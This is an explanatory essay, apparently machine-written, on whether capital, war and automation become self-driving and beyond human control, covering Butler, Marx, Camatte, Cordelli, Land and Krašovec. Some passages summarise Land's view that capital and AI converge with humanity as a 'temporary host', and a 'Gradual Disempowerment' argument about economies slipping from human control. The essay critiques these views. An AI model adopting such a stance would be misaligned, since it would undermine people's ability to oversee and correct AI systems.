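# Do capital, war and automation drive themselves beyond human control?

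## What it means for a process to drive itself

Since the nineteenth century, some people have argued that economic growth, military competition and the automation of both drive themselves. Profits pay for the investment that brings further profits, and one state's weapons give its rival a reason to build more. They argue that as machines take over first the labour and then the decisions in both fields, the processes depend less on people, until people can no longer stop or redirect them. Critics reply that people and institutions have always directed growth and war, though often badly.

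Much of the disagreement comes from imprecise language. Someone who says that capital or war "runs itself" may mean that it speeds up, that it needs no workers, that it moves in a direction nobody chose, or that nobody could stop it. Each claim needs its own evidence, but an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

### Automatic, autonomous, autonomised

Automation is the transfer of a task from people to machines. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines it similarly, as a device or system independently performing a function that a human formerly carried out. This definition does not specify who chose the function or for what purpose.

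Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found that people use "autonomy" to mean at least three things. The first is the machine's relation to a human controller. It may stop and wait for a person (a human "in the loop"), run while a person watches and can step in ("on the loop"), or run with nobody able to intervene ("out of the loop"). The second is the machine's complexity, on a scale from a tripwire to a robot that teaches itself to walk. The third is the task being automated, which has to be specified because a mine and a toaster both work by simple switches with no one in the loop, but pose very different risks.

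In the dispute over capital and war, "autonomous" means moving by rules that people did not give. A mechanical thermostat is fully automatic but not autonomous in this sense. When the room cools, a metal strip bends and closes a circuit, which turns the heating on. When the room warms, the strip straightens and the heating goes off. This can continue for years in an empty house, with no human supervision. But somebody chose twenty degrees, and nothing in the device can change that number or replace warmth with another goal.

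Autonomisation is the process by which something people made comes to operate by its own rules and impose them on people. The word comes from readers of Marx. One of them, the French writer Jacques Camatte, used it in *Capital and Community* to describe how social relations and the products of human activity turn into an oppressive force. *The Despotism of Capital*, an essay on his work, describes it as production, exchange, rent and the state fusing and escaping the limits that people once placed on them.

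Autonomisation does not require machinery. In a town with many bakers, buyers and sellers together set the price of bread, but no single baker can choose it, and one who ignores it loses either customers or money. The bread market is thus mildly autonomised without being automated, while a thermostat is automated without being autonomised. The British philosopher Nick Land nearly equates the two in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, which describes capitalism's growing "autonomy, or automation". The Slovenian sociologist Primož Krašovec distinguishes them in *Real Subsumption of Intelligence and the End of the Culture Industry*, where he treats machines that execute human programs as only a stage on the way to machines that learn for themselves.

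### Governors, fires and bank runs

Feedback is the mechanism behind most versions of the claim. It exists wherever the result of a process acts back on the process.

James Watt's steam-engine governor is the classic example of negative feedback. Two heavy balls hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and pull levers that partly close the steam valve. When it slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again. Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), defined a governor as the part of a machine that keeps its velocity nearly uniform. It can't keep the velocity exactly uniform because it responds only after the speed has changed. If x is the difference between the engine's speed and its proper speed, x changes at a rate of roughly −kx, where k is the strength of the correction, and so shrinks towards zero. The Clerk Maxwell Foundation traces both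 "governor" and "cybernetics", the study of control and communication, to the Greek word for a steersman.

Feedback is positive when a departure from the starting point produces a larger departure. A fire heats the wood next to it, which catches and gives off more heat. Bank runs also grow this way. Banks lend out most of their deposits and keep only a little in cash, so when a rumour of trouble leads some depositors to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and each withdrawal makes the bank more likely to run out of cash.

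How far such a process goes depends on how many further events each event sets off. If each withdrawal from a bank provokes, on average, half of another, a hundred initial withdrawals lead to about two hundred in all, and the run ends. If each provokes two, the number of new withdrawals keeps doubling until the bank runs out of cash or closes. Epidemiologists likewise track how many people each patient infects. If each patient in a well-mixed population would infect three others, new infections stop increasing once two-thirds of the population is immune, even though a third can still be infected, because each patient then infects only one other person on average.

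Positive feedback therefore ends when something it needs runs short, such as fuel, cash or people without immunity. With a ceiling K, the growth rate becomes kx(1 − x/K), which is almost the same as kx while x is much smaller than K. Early acceleration is thus weak evidence that a process has no ceiling.

Land describes capitalism as a positive feedback circuit in which commerce and industry stimulate each other. An obvious objection is that the circuit consumes resources that could run out. In *Capital, War and Love*, Krašovec argues that capitalist technology makes new natural resources available before the old ones run out. Seventeenth-century Europeans feared a shortage of wood because their technology had little use for coal, and oil was a curiosity until nineteenth-century industry could burn it. This history is evidence against a fixed limit on resources, but it doesn't show that the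 next substitute will always arrive in time. People also did the searching and inventing in each of these cases, so it remains an open question whether the circuit could run without them.

### Four claims that people run together

A process is *self-reinforcing* if its output makes it grow further. A bank run is self-reinforcing because withdrawals prompt more withdrawals. But it consists entirely of human decisions, and it ends at the latest when the deposits run out, or sooner if a government credibly guarantees them.

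A *self-sufficient* process is one that could continue without human labour, purchases or decisions. A coal seam under Centralia, Pennsylvania, has burned since 1962, even after nearly all the inhabitants left. But the fire does not tend toward any particular outcome. It spreads where there is coal and air, and goes out when either runs out.

To be *self-directing*, a process must move steadily towards an end that no person or group set for it. Bacteria in a flask with a weak dose of antibiotic become more resistant over the generations, and when one mutation fails to protect them, another often does. This gives the process a direction that the coal fire lacks, even if nobody intended it. A technician can still stop it quickly by pouring bleach into the flask.

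A process is *beyond control* if people could not stop or redirect it even if most of them wanted to. The influenza epidemic of 1918 came close, because almost everyone wanted it to end and no government could end it. An epidemic can be beyond control even though the virus has no aims and could not last a week without human bodies to infect.

So none of the four claims entails the next, and being beyond control does not entail any of the others. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, objected that the French sociologist Jacques Ellul's account of autonomous technology ignored human agency. According to the encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology*, Winner thought that people had let technology grow out of control by overlooking its political side, but that it drifts without a fixed direction and has no life of its own. He rejects the third claim and accepts something like the fourth,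 but only in part, because people who lost control through neglect might regain it by paying attention.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests largely because they depended on human participation. If so, an economy that could run without people would also tend to slip beyond their control. This inference depends on a historical claim about why institutions have served people so far, which needs evidence of its own.

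### Purpose without anyone who has it

Selection explains how an economy can seem to direct itself without having a mind. If only the firms or armies that grow survive, then after a while all the survivors are ones that grow, and the population looks as if it aimed at growth.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian proposed dropping the assumption that firms maximise profit and treating the economic system as a mechanism that selects some firms and discards the rest. Essential Scholars' *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) illustrates the point with drivers leaving Chicago by many roads, only one of which has petrol stations. The drivers who get far will all be on that road, whether they studied a map or tossed a coin. Alchian did not deny that people plan, but he called individual motivation and foresight sufficient but not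 necessary, in a passage quoted in Athenarium's *Uncertainty and the guide to action*. Economists can therefore model firms "as if" they had an aim that their managers may never have held, as Manne and Zywicki explain in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (2014).

Selection can happen without anyone failing. If fifty of a hundred equal-sized firms reinvest and grow by 5% a year, while the other fifty pay out their profits and stay the same size, then after fifty years the growing firms will be more than eleven times their original size and make up 92% of the industry. An observer would describe the industry as committed to expansion, even though no manager had changed policy and no firm had closed.

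The result of selection depends on the test that survivors must pass. Alchian's test is positive profit, so a firm need not maximise profit or grow. A shop that earns a modest living for sixty years and never opens a second branch passes. Firms must grow to survive only where not growing brings losses, which varies by trade. Krašovec thinks not growing brings losses in capitalism generally, because a company that raises its productivity can cut its prices, and its competitors must keep up. He also distinguishes competition between companies, in which each gains by improving itself, from war, in which one side gains what the other loses. Selection among armies may therefore favour different traits from selection among firms, even if both reward size.

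People can also set the test that selection applies. A dog breeder uses selection to change a breed in the direction the breeder wants. A legislature that taxes one kind of business and subsidises another changes which firms survive without giving any of them an order. Selection can explain a direction nobody chose, but a process's direction may also come from the people who decide what counts as success.

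### Butler's letter

Samuel Butler described nearly all of this in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* that he signed Cellarius. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that Butler, a young Englishman, had read *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in New Zealand. His letter treats machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever, and the small, agile pocket watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He wrote that people were giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. He thought people were building their own successors and would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to man, domesticated and on the whole kindly treated.

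Butler argued that machines develop through selection, with usefulness to people doing for them what natural selection does for plants and animals. He acknowledged that the machines of his day needed people to feed them, repair them and above all build more of them, and that they would depend on people to survive as a kind until they could reproduce. But he expected human interest to push towards machines that make machines, and he noted that machinery was already helping to produce machinery.

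Butler ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, though it is hard to tell how serious he is. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he says, the objection proves that the servitude has already begun and that people have raised a race "beyond our power to destroy". This argument has been popular ever since, but it proves less than it seems to. People may be unable to give up all machinery at once and still be able to give up some of it, or steer what they keep. Butler also says that people acquiesce in their bondage, which makes his case even less clear, because his evidence does not show whether they are unable to stop the process or just do not want to.

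### From Butler to the AI researchers

On the military side the idea is older than Butler's letter: Carl von Clausewitz's *On War* appeared in 1832. The main later statements, for and around the claim, are these:

- 1863: Samuel Butler, "Darwin Among the Machines"; he reused it in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne, in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man*, notes.
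- 1867: Karl Marx, the first volume of *Capital*.
- 1954: Jacques Ellul, *La Technique*, in English *The Technological Society* (1964).
- 1970: Lewis Mumford, *The Pentagon of Power*, which discusses Butler's letter, according to Rekveld, in *darwin among the machines*.
- 1972: Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, *Anti-Oedipus*.
- 1973: Camatte, *The Wandering of Humanity*.
- 1977: Winner, *Autonomous Technology*.
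- 1990s onwards: Nick Land's essays.
- 2013: Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics".
- 2015: Allan Dafoe's work on technological determinism.
- 2021: Primož Krašovec, *Tujost kapitala* ("Alien Capital").
- 2025: Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Those who accept the claim and those who reject it disagree on three questions. Can an economy run and grow without people working, buying and deciding what to invest in? Does the speed of machines prevent people from making decisions in war, or do people keep control of the decisions that matter by making them earlier? And can people stop a process that competition rewards, when the first to stop may lose to those who continue?

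## Marx: capital as a process whose end is its own growth

Four years after Butler's letter placed the self-acting power in machines, Karl Marx placed it in money invested for profit. Many later writers who call capital autonomous start from a few pages of his work. He argued that such investment can have only one purpose, to make more money, and that the owner's other wishes make little difference.

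### Buying in order to sell

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx distinguishes two ways that money is used in exchange. A peasant sells a quarter of corn for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes. Marx writes this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. The exchange ends once the peasant has the clothes he wanted, and if he sells more corn next year, it will be because he needs something else. A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. Marx writes this as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment that he calls surplus-value. He calls the growth of value through production valorisation.

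Corn and clothes serve different needs, so it makes sense to exchange them even at equal value. But a merchant who starts and ends with £100 has gained nothing, so his exchange has a point only if he ends with more. Reaching £110 gives him no reason to stop, because £110 is as limited an amount as £100 was, and his reason for turning £100 into £110 is also a reason for turning £110 into £121. If he reinvests everything at 10% a round, he has about £259 after ten rounds, whereas he would still have £100 if he spent the extra £10 each time. Marx found the distinction in Aristotle, who thought that managing a household has a natural limit, since a family can use only so much, and that making money has none.

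None of this forces anybody to go on. A merchant may decide that £110 is enough and retire. Marx's definition excludes him, because an owner counts as a capitalist only so far as the pursuit of ever more wealth is the sole motive of his business. Marx calls such a person "capital personified". He needs competition to show that real owners have to behave this way.

### Two cloth makers

Suppose two manufacturers, Ashworth and Booth, sell the same cloth at 11 shillings a piece, and each piece costs them 10 to make. Ashworth buys a better loom, which cuts his cost to 8. He lowers his price to 9½, so he earns 1½ shillings a piece instead of 1, and Booth's customers switch to him. Booth now sells nothing at 11 and loses half a shilling on every piece he sells at 9½. He can buy the loom or close. If he buys it, the two undercut each other until the price settles at about 9, and each again earns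 1 shilling a piece. When a loom that cuts the cost to 7 comes on sale, they face the same pressure to buy it.

Booth faces the same choice whether he is greedy, devout or fond of his old looms. Ashworth may not have wanted the new loom either, and may have bought it only because he expected Booth to buy one. *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital*, which discusses recent readings by Michael Heinrich and Søren Mau, argues more generally that capitalists wield the power of capital only as personifications of it, and that market competition strongly shapes what they do.

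Alchian's survival test, positive profit, was lenient enough for a contented shopkeeper to pass for sixty years. In Booth's case, the test gets harder each time a firm does well on it. But the example assumes that customers switch easily and that no patent, cartel or tariff protects Booth. It also shows less than Marx wanted, because Booth has to reinvest but has to *grow* only if the new loom needs a larger output than the old one to pay for itself. That was often true of factory machinery, but it is less true in trades such as hairdressing.

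Moishe Postone, a historian at the University of Chicago, called this pattern a treadmill and described it using Marx's theory of value, in which a commodity's value depends on the average labour time needed to make it with the methods then in general use. *Real subsumption* explains the argument with Marx's example of weaving. Suppose a handloom weaver makes one yard of cloth an hour and a power loom doubles this. While handlooms are the norm, a yard counts as an hour's labour, so an hour at the power loom yields two hours' worth of value. Once everyone has a power loom, a yard counts as only half an hour's labour, so an hour's work yields twice as much cloth as it did on the handloom but the same value.

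According to *The treadmill of capitalism*, where wealth means value, the gain from higher productivity lasts only until the new method is in general use. Owners who want more surplus-value must then raise productivity again from the higher level, and people still need wages however many goods there are. If wealth meant goods, people could use a doubling of productivity to make twice as much cloth or to halve the working day.

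Postone's version depends on the labour theory of value, which most economists reject, whereas Booth's predicament depends only on prices and costs. Postone's version also only partly fits the history of working hours, since the usual working week in industrial countries has fallen from sixty hours or more in the mid-nineteenth century to about forty. *Moishe Postone's Time, labour and social domination*, a review on the website libcom, criticises Postone for claiming to explain the Soviet Union and late twentieth-century capitalism without offering a concrete analysis of either.

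### The worker as watchman

The new loom also changes the weaver's position. At a handloom, the weaver sets the pace. The *Grundrisse*, Marx's notebooks of 1857–58, describes the factory as an automatic system driven by "a moving power that moves itself", with the workers only its "conscious linkages". The machine is the product of earlier labour, and Marx argues that this past labour now rules the living worker. Elsewhere in the notebooks, he describes the human being stepping to the side of production to become its "watchman and regulator".

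*Marx against Marx* summarises why owners would build such a system. Part of the working day covers the worker's living costs, and the rest yields surplus-value for the owner. If living costs take six hours of a ten-hour day, the owner gets the other four. If machines make food and clothing cheap enough for four hours to cover living costs, the owner gets six hours from the same ten-hour day.

Marx did not blame the machinery itself, though these passages read like a forecast of full automation. In *Capital*'s chapter on machinery, he takes up two descriptions of the automatic factory by Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired factories. In the first, skilled workers tend a system of machines. In the second, the factory is a vast automaton and the workers are subordinate to it. Marx held that the first description fits any large-scale use of machinery, while the second fits its use by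 capital. The same looms could therefore stand in either factory, and the difference is who owns them and for what purpose they run. On this account, smashing the machines, as Butler proposed, would not address the cause.

### Money that seems to grow by itself

Marx called value in the circuit M–C–M′ an "automatic subject", which the older English translation of *Capital* softens to "automatically active character". A subject here is whatever persists through a series of changes. When a merchant's £100 turns into cotton and then into £110, value persists while its form changes from money to cotton and back. It is automatic in the sense that the end of each round starts the next. In *Automatic subject*, Micaloni extends this idea from the circuit to Marx's account of large-scale industry.

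Readers disagree about how literally to take the phrase. Marx surrounds it with jokes about an "occult quality" and a goose's golden eggs, which suggests that he was partly describing how things look to people who deal in money. The German critic Robert Kurz, in *Domination without a subject (part two)*, takes it as a metaphor for rule without a ruler, since the thing that rules has no consciousness and no "address and zip code". Nick Land took it much more literally.

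The jokes belong to Marx's theory of commodity fetishism, which holds that in a market the relations between people look like properties of things. When frost kills coffee bushes in Brazil, a shopper in London sees only that coffee costs more. The price seems to be a property of the coffee, but it results from what growers, shippers and other shoppers have done. According to *Mind Control Without Controller*, the illusion arises because these intermediate steps are opaque to the people who take part in them. Understanding the steps does not remove their effect, since a shopper who knows about the frost still pays the higher price.

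Interest was Marx's clearest case. *Capital Vol. III Part V*, which Friedrich Engels published from Marx's drafts, gives the example of a £1,000 loan at 5%, which comes back after a year as £1,050. The lender sees only M–M′, money becoming more money, and yielding interest seems as natural to money as bearing pears is to a pear tree. But the borrower had to put the money to use in between. Suppose he bought yarn, hired weavers and made a profit of £150. In a footnote, Marx divides such a profit into equal parts: the borrower pays £50 in interest, lives on £50 and reinvests £50. Without the weavers' work, there would have been no cloth, and the borrower would have had to pay the interest from his own savings.

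The German word for this is *Verselbständigung*, literally "becoming independent", which "autonomisation" translates. The result of production separates from the production and, in Marx's phrase, "acquires an independent existence". This independence is real for the borrower, who owes the £50 whether or not the cloth sells, but it is an illusion in that the money has done none of the work.

Marx's favourite example of the illusion that capital grows by itself was Richard Price, an eighteenth-century writer on public finance. Price calculated that a penny lent at 5% compound interest at the birth of Christ would have grown by the 1770s into more gold than 150 million solid-gold earths. At simple interest it would have grown to seven shillings and fourpence halfpenny. William Pitt, the prime minister, based a fund for paying off the national debt on this idea. Price's arithmetic was right,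 but Marx thought he was wrong to treat capital as a "self-regulating automaton" and ignore the labour that has to produce each year's interest.

Marx saw several obstacles to the growth of Price's penny. Existing equipment loses value as new equipment becomes cheaper to make, so a loom that cost £100 may be worth £60 once a machine shop can build one for £60. The number of workers and the length of the day also limit growth, because surplus-value comes from working time. If a factory has ten times as much machinery per worker, each worker must do ten times as much surplus labour to keep the rate of profit the same, so four hours a day would become forty.

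### Has capital escaped?

Jacques Camatte thought that capital had passed this limit and that Marx had failed to foresee it. He had worked with the Italian communist Amadeo Bordiga, and after the French uprising of May 1968 he stopped believing that the working class would free everyone else. In *The Wandering of Humanity* (1973), Camatte argues that each product contains so little labour that labour time no longer governs value. He also argues that because nearly everyone works for a wage, the capitalist disappears as a distinct figure, and organisations compete where classes used to.

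He argues that capital also remakes people in its image by shaping what they want. His example is advertising, and he quotes a marketing expert on the need to make the average American feel moral about buying a second or third car. He thinks opposition fails because capital eventually absorbs the organisations that fight it. He therefore concludes that capital has "run away", a term he takes from the cyberneticians. If humanity is not destroyed, he thinks people might become accessories of an automated system, change into a perfectly programmable species, or chase satisfactions that always lie in the future. He doesn't think even free goods would offer an escape, because people who received a ration in return for prescribed activity would wish they had money again.

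Camatte noticed early that capital might outlast the rule of a capitalist class, and that consumers can drive a process as much as owners do. But an advertising man's advice is weak evidence that human nature has changed, and a theory that treats resistance as another sign of absorption is hard to disprove. His account also describes a less complete absorption than his language suggests. He writes that capital must still draw on human activity and praise human creativity to continue, and that even in the automated future people keep "an executive role". He also did not give up on ending capital's rule. The introduction to the English edition of Camatte reports that he and his comrades wanted to recover a lost human community by creating a new way of life.

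Heinrich, a German scholar of Marx, and the political theorist Werner Bonefeld take the opposite view. In *Critical Theory and the Critique of Political Economy*, Bonefeld accepts that social relations appear as "self-moving economic things", but insists that the economic world remains one of definite social relations. Heinrich likewise holds that value exists only through money and exchange, and so through what people do. In their view, capital's autonomy is a real appearance, which constrains people but lasts only while they keep acting in the ways that produce it.

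Banknotes work like this. A shopkeeper who refuses them because they are only paper loses his customers and changes nothing, but if everybody refused them at once, they would become worthless. So no individual can escape the arrangement, even though people sustain it together. They could end it if they acted together, but we can't tell from an analysis of value whether they can get themselves to do so.

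Other readers think this discussion leaves out the people who already push back. Postone denied that the conflict between classes is capitalism's basic contradiction. Workers' Liberty, a British socialist group, quotes and disputes passages in which he granted that workers' struggles had made capitalism more democratic and humane, but did not expect their victory to bring socialism. The history of factory law gives his critics some support. A mill owner who shortened the working day on his own risked Booth's fate. In 1847, after years of agitation by workers and their allies, Parliament limited the hours of women and young people in all textile mills at once, so the mills still competed but within a limit that people had set.

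### The rule of none

In *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None* (Cordelli, 2026), Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher at Chicago, moves the argument from labour to investment. She starts by observing that owning a factory is not enough to keep it running. Somebody must also expect it to make a profit and invest in it for that reason. In the early 1980s, factories in the American rust belt closed because investors no longer expected enough profit from them, though much of their equipment could still make steel and cars. Investment therefore determines which industries grow, which shrink and which inventions get a chance.

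No one makes investment decisions for society as a whole. Each investor guesses what others will value, and none controls the result. Cordelli also denies that investors rule as a class. In her words, "The mode of investment rules, not the investors." Investors have no procedure for deciding together, they compete, and their interests diverge. A fund manager may gain where a pensioner loses, and a climate law that hurts the owners of oil shares helps the owners of wind farms.

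She disagrees with Heinrich and Postone about what is wrong with this. They describe it as impersonal domination, which she considers incoherent because being dominated means being subject to somebody's will, and a market has no will. She thinks the problem is alienation. She imagines a computer that makes all the large decisions in your life sensibly, openly and for reasons you could accept. Something would still be wrong, because you could not regard the life as your own. In her view, citizens likewise cannot regard a society as their own when investment markets determine its future. She also thinks that not all value has to come from labour, and that if capitalism could exist without value-producing labour, people would still be alienated under it.

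Even if no one rules the whole system, some people still have considerable power over others within it. An employer at the mercy of the stock market can still dismiss a worker. The rust belt is an awkward example of the rule of none, because identifiable officials had a large part in what happened there. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, raised interest rates steeply to bring down inflation, which made holding money more attractive than investing in factories. Cordelli does not claim that investment is beyond human control. She wants a central agency to plan its main lines, with public banks, citizens' assemblies and controls on the movement of capital across borders, but she would leave consumption and the choice of jobs unplanned.

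### Which of the four claims Marx supports

Marx's argument most strongly supports the claim that capital is self-reinforcing, since the M′ of one round is the M of the next. It also partly supports the claim that capital is self-directing. Ashworth and Booth each intend to make a profit, but neither intends the endless fall in cloth prices that they cause together, and whichever of them stops first loses out to the other. Nobody plans this direction, although it results from people's plans and is only as steady as the competition between them.

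Marx denied that capital is self-sufficient. He wrote that the value of past labour survives and grows only through contact with living labour. But this denial depends on his definition of value, under which only human labour creates new value. By that definition, a factory without workers could produce any amount of cloth without creating new value. Someone who measures growth in cloth or profits can accept everything Marx wrote about competition and still question whether growth requires workers.

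Booth, on his own, can neither opt out of the process nor control it. But Marx ended his chapter on interest by stating that past labour dominates living labour only as long as the social relations of capital last, and he expected workers to end them. His analysis gives a reason to think they could, because those relations consist of what people do, but much less reason to think they would. By 1973 Camatte had stopped believing that they would.

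## Land and Krašovec: capital as a machine intelligence in the making

Nick Land agrees with Camatte that capital is escaping human control, and he welcomes it. In the 1990s he taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, where, according to 421's *Nick Land*, he was one of the main influences on the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. His starting point was *Anti-Oedipus*, in which Deleuze and Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push it further, and suggested that they "accelerate the process". They hoped people would free themselves from capital this way, but in Land's version capital frees itself, as the Lithuanian philosopher Linartas Tuomas (2022) points out in *Akseleracijos ekstazė* ("The Ecstasy of Acceleration").

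### Land's argument, step by step

Land writes in slogans and seldom puts his premises in order. Pieced together from several short texts, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. *Commerce and industry excite each other.* Cheap factory cloth attracts new buyers, and their money pays for more factories. Land's word for the pair is "techonomic", because he sees little difference between technology and economics once the circuit is running. *Teleoplexy*, published by Urbanomic, borrows the reason from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who thought that production yields more when it takes a more roundabout route. Someone who spends a week knotting a net, instead of catching fish by hand, is saving and improving technology in a single act.
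2. *The circuit breaks out of whatever would hold it steady.* Deleuze and Guattari called this "deterritorialization", and Land equates it with positive feedback. A guild or a tariff works the other way, like Watt's governor. Capitalism with no such governor is what Land means by "uncompensated".
3. *As the circuit closes, it shows "ever greater autonomy, or automation".* A circuit closes as it comes to supply its own needs. Land's main example is the digital currency Bitcoin, the subject of his *Crypto-Current, An Introduction to Bitcoin and Philosophy*. The computers that check Bitcoin transactions earn new coins for doing so. Their owners therefore keep the system running by pursuing profit, and no bank or state has to vouch for it.
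4. *Means displace ends.* People built markets and machines to get food, clothing and comfort. Land thinks that growth has since become its own purpose, with "no conceivable meaning beside self-amplification".
5. *Capitalism and artificial intelligence have the same destination.* Land (2014), in *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, called this the one question behind twenty years of his work. ("Teleological" refers to the end towards which something moves.) Markets produce order without a planner, and engineers had got complex behaviour out of very simple robot parts. Land suspected that the two were converging.
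6. *Humanity is "its temporary host, not its master".* Capital needs human hands and brains for now, much as a parasite needs a body.
7. *The time for collective decision shrinks.* People assume that they will always have as long to think as they used to. Land treats this time as a quantity that falls as change speeds up, until institutions can no longer decide anything before events have moved on.

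Land writes that the point of analysing capitalism is to do more of it. He does not offer his account as a warning, and he writes that the colder kind of accelerationists tend to laugh at people who say "We have to do something".

The claim that commerce and industry stimulate each other is the best-supported part of Land's account, since it is roughly Marx's M–C–M′ with machinery added. But it doesn't show that growth has become the economy's only purpose. If a library's readers pay fees that buy more books, and those books attract more readers, the library's growth reinforces itself, but people still go there to read. Land needs a further argument that the purposes of buyers and workers no longer affect what the economy does.

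The 2014 remarks link capital to AI through a resemblance between two debates. People who want governments to leave markets alone and people who expect intelligence to emerge from simple components talk in similar terms, and in both fields others want safeguards. This resemblance doesn't show that capital and AI are the same thing, since starlings also form flocks without a leader, and a flock is not a market. A better argument is that firms will pay for anything that does mental work more cheaply, so profit finances AI and AI raises profit. This would explain why capital and AI grow together, but it is a weaker claim than identity because it treats them as two things that help each other.

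Land's point about time is harder to dismiss. Suppose a parliament needs three years to study a technology, draft a law and bring it into force. If the technology changes every twelve years, the law fits it for nine of them, but if it changes every two years, the law is out of date before it takes effect. This can happen without anyone defeating the parliament. The parliament can avoid the problem by writing laws about harms rather than devices. A law against fraud, for example, still applies when swindlers change their equipment.

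### Alien Capital

Primož Krašovec's *Alien Capital* reaches similar conclusions but relies more on economics and less on prophecy. KINO!'s *All That Is Human Will Evaporate* says the book describes capitalism as a system of self-improving technology that depends less and less on human society, and even on the economy. *Primož Krašovec*, Kuhar's (2022) review of the book, reports Krašovec's view that capitalism began inside economic relations but will in time discard them as technology takes over their functions. Krašovec describes financial derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, as the first wholly economic form of money, free of politics.

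Krašovec describes the same mechanism that caught Ashworth and Booth, in which competition rewards better technology whether or not it improves anyone's life. He allows that wages can rise along with profits if productivity grows fast enough, but such a rise would be a side effect.

In *Capital, War and Love*, Krašovec illustrates this indifference with the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an artificial companion. She is talking to hundreds of other people at once, and she eventually leaves because she has outgrown human conversation, though she bears him no ill will. Krašovec finds this colder than the killer robots of the *Terminator* films, which at least take an interest in human beings. The example conveys well what he means by "alien", but fiction isn't evidence of how capital will behave.

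Krašovec reasons more soberly than Land, but his tone is not always sober. Kuhar complains that his book often reads as a glorification of capitalism. Krašovec suspects that the new technology changes too fast for theory to grasp, so he gives up the usual citations and consistent argument. Kuhar objects to this form too, because he never makes clear what theory cannot grasp or what his book captures that a theory could not. KINO! accepts that Krašovec has spotted some real tendencies but finds his conclusions premature. It doubts that humanity is already redundant, or that reality has changed too much for human language to describe.

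### Is competition a war?

Krašovec opens *Capital, War and Love* with a sentence from Land's *Crypto-Current*, "Capital is essentially capitals, at war among themselves", and then asks, "Or is it?" Land argues that the political left wants to bring the economy back under politics while capital tries to escape, that this is never a fight between two sides because capital is many rivals, and that capital advances by fragmenting.

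Krašovec accepts that there are only rival capitals but denies that they are at war, because war is zero-sum. If two princes hold fifty villages each and one seizes ten, the other has forty, and the total is still a hundred, or less if the armies burnt some. He thinks struggles for influence at a royal court were also zero-sum, and that struggles for votes still are. Capitalist firms, by contrast, don't meet during production. Each improves its own methods, and they learn how they compare only when their goods reach the market, so he likens them to runners on parallel tracks. Both may end up producing more than either did before. The loser is exhausted rather than conquered, as its money and capacity for research run out.

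He supports this with the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's distinction between bullies and competitors. A bully presses harder when the other side looks weak and backs down when it looks strong, while a competitor tries harder when the rival pulls ahead and relaxes when the rival falls behind. Booth, the cloth maker, acted as a competitor when he bought his loom because Ashworth had a better one.

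The distinction is useful but less clean than Krašovec makes it. A town buys only so much cloth on any given day, so when Ashworth wins a customer, Booth loses one. Krašovec calls such losses collateral damage, but Booth still bears them. A peacetime arms race, meanwhile, fits the picture of parallel tracks rather well. Each state improves its own forces without touching the other's, and by Bateson's test the two are competitors, since each builds more when the other looks stronger. Only the fighting itself is clearly zero-sum or negative-sum.

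Capital and war are better understood as two processes that can feed each other than as a single process. Conquest transfers wealth and destroys some of it, so an army depends on an economy that other people keep going. Evidence that capital reinforces itself is therefore not evidence that war does. The two also differ when rivals agree to stop. Halting an arms race may make the populations of both states safer and richer, whereas two firms that agree to stop undercutting each other have formed a cartel, and their customers pay for it. The public case for arms treaties therefore has no exact counterpart for agreements between competing firms.

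### Who buys the goods?

According to Krašovec in *Automated Consumption*, the most common objection to *Alien Capital* is that capital isn't self-sufficient because it needs people to buy what it produces. Critics grant that machines might one day make everything, but they argue that people would still do the buying "manually".

His quickest answer is that household shopping is negligible compared with capital's trade with itself, mostly in financial instruments. This compares the wrong quantities. If two banks sell the same £1 million bond back and forth a hundred times, they record £100 million of trade but produce nothing. The bond is worth £1 million only because investors expect the borrower to repay it, usually out of income from selling something.

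He then develops two replies that he finds more interesting in theory. One is that consumption is already largely automatic. Advertising algorithms work on affect, the feelings that arise before a person reflects, so tapping on a picture of shoes may involve very little decision. This may be true, but it concerns who directs the purchase, while the objection was about who pays for it. Consumers who buy without thinking are easier to steer, but they are still needed to pay. A subscription can renew for years without its owner thinking about it, but it stops when the account is empty.

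The other reply is bolder. Krašovec argues that, for capital, consumption is only a way for units of production to communicate. Producers learn from sales what to make. If capital found a better channel, it could leave the market altogether and do without consumers. Large companies already do something like this internally. A car maker's engine plant supplies the assembly plant according to a schedule instead of selling it engines. A whole economy of machines could conceivably work this way, but the car maker's schedule starts from an estimate of how many people will buy cars. Without those people, the machines would need another purpose, most likely building more machines. The idea is coherent, but nobody has seen an instance of it.

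It also creates a problem for the rest of Krašovec's theory. In his account, firms face pressure to improve only when they compare their products on the market and receive price signals. An economy that had left the market would lack that pressure, so he would need to explain what keeps the technology improving. Kuhar rightly asks why the new forms should still count as capitalist. If capital is money that has to return as more money, production without sales isn't capital, and the forecast implies that technology will outlast capital as well as people.

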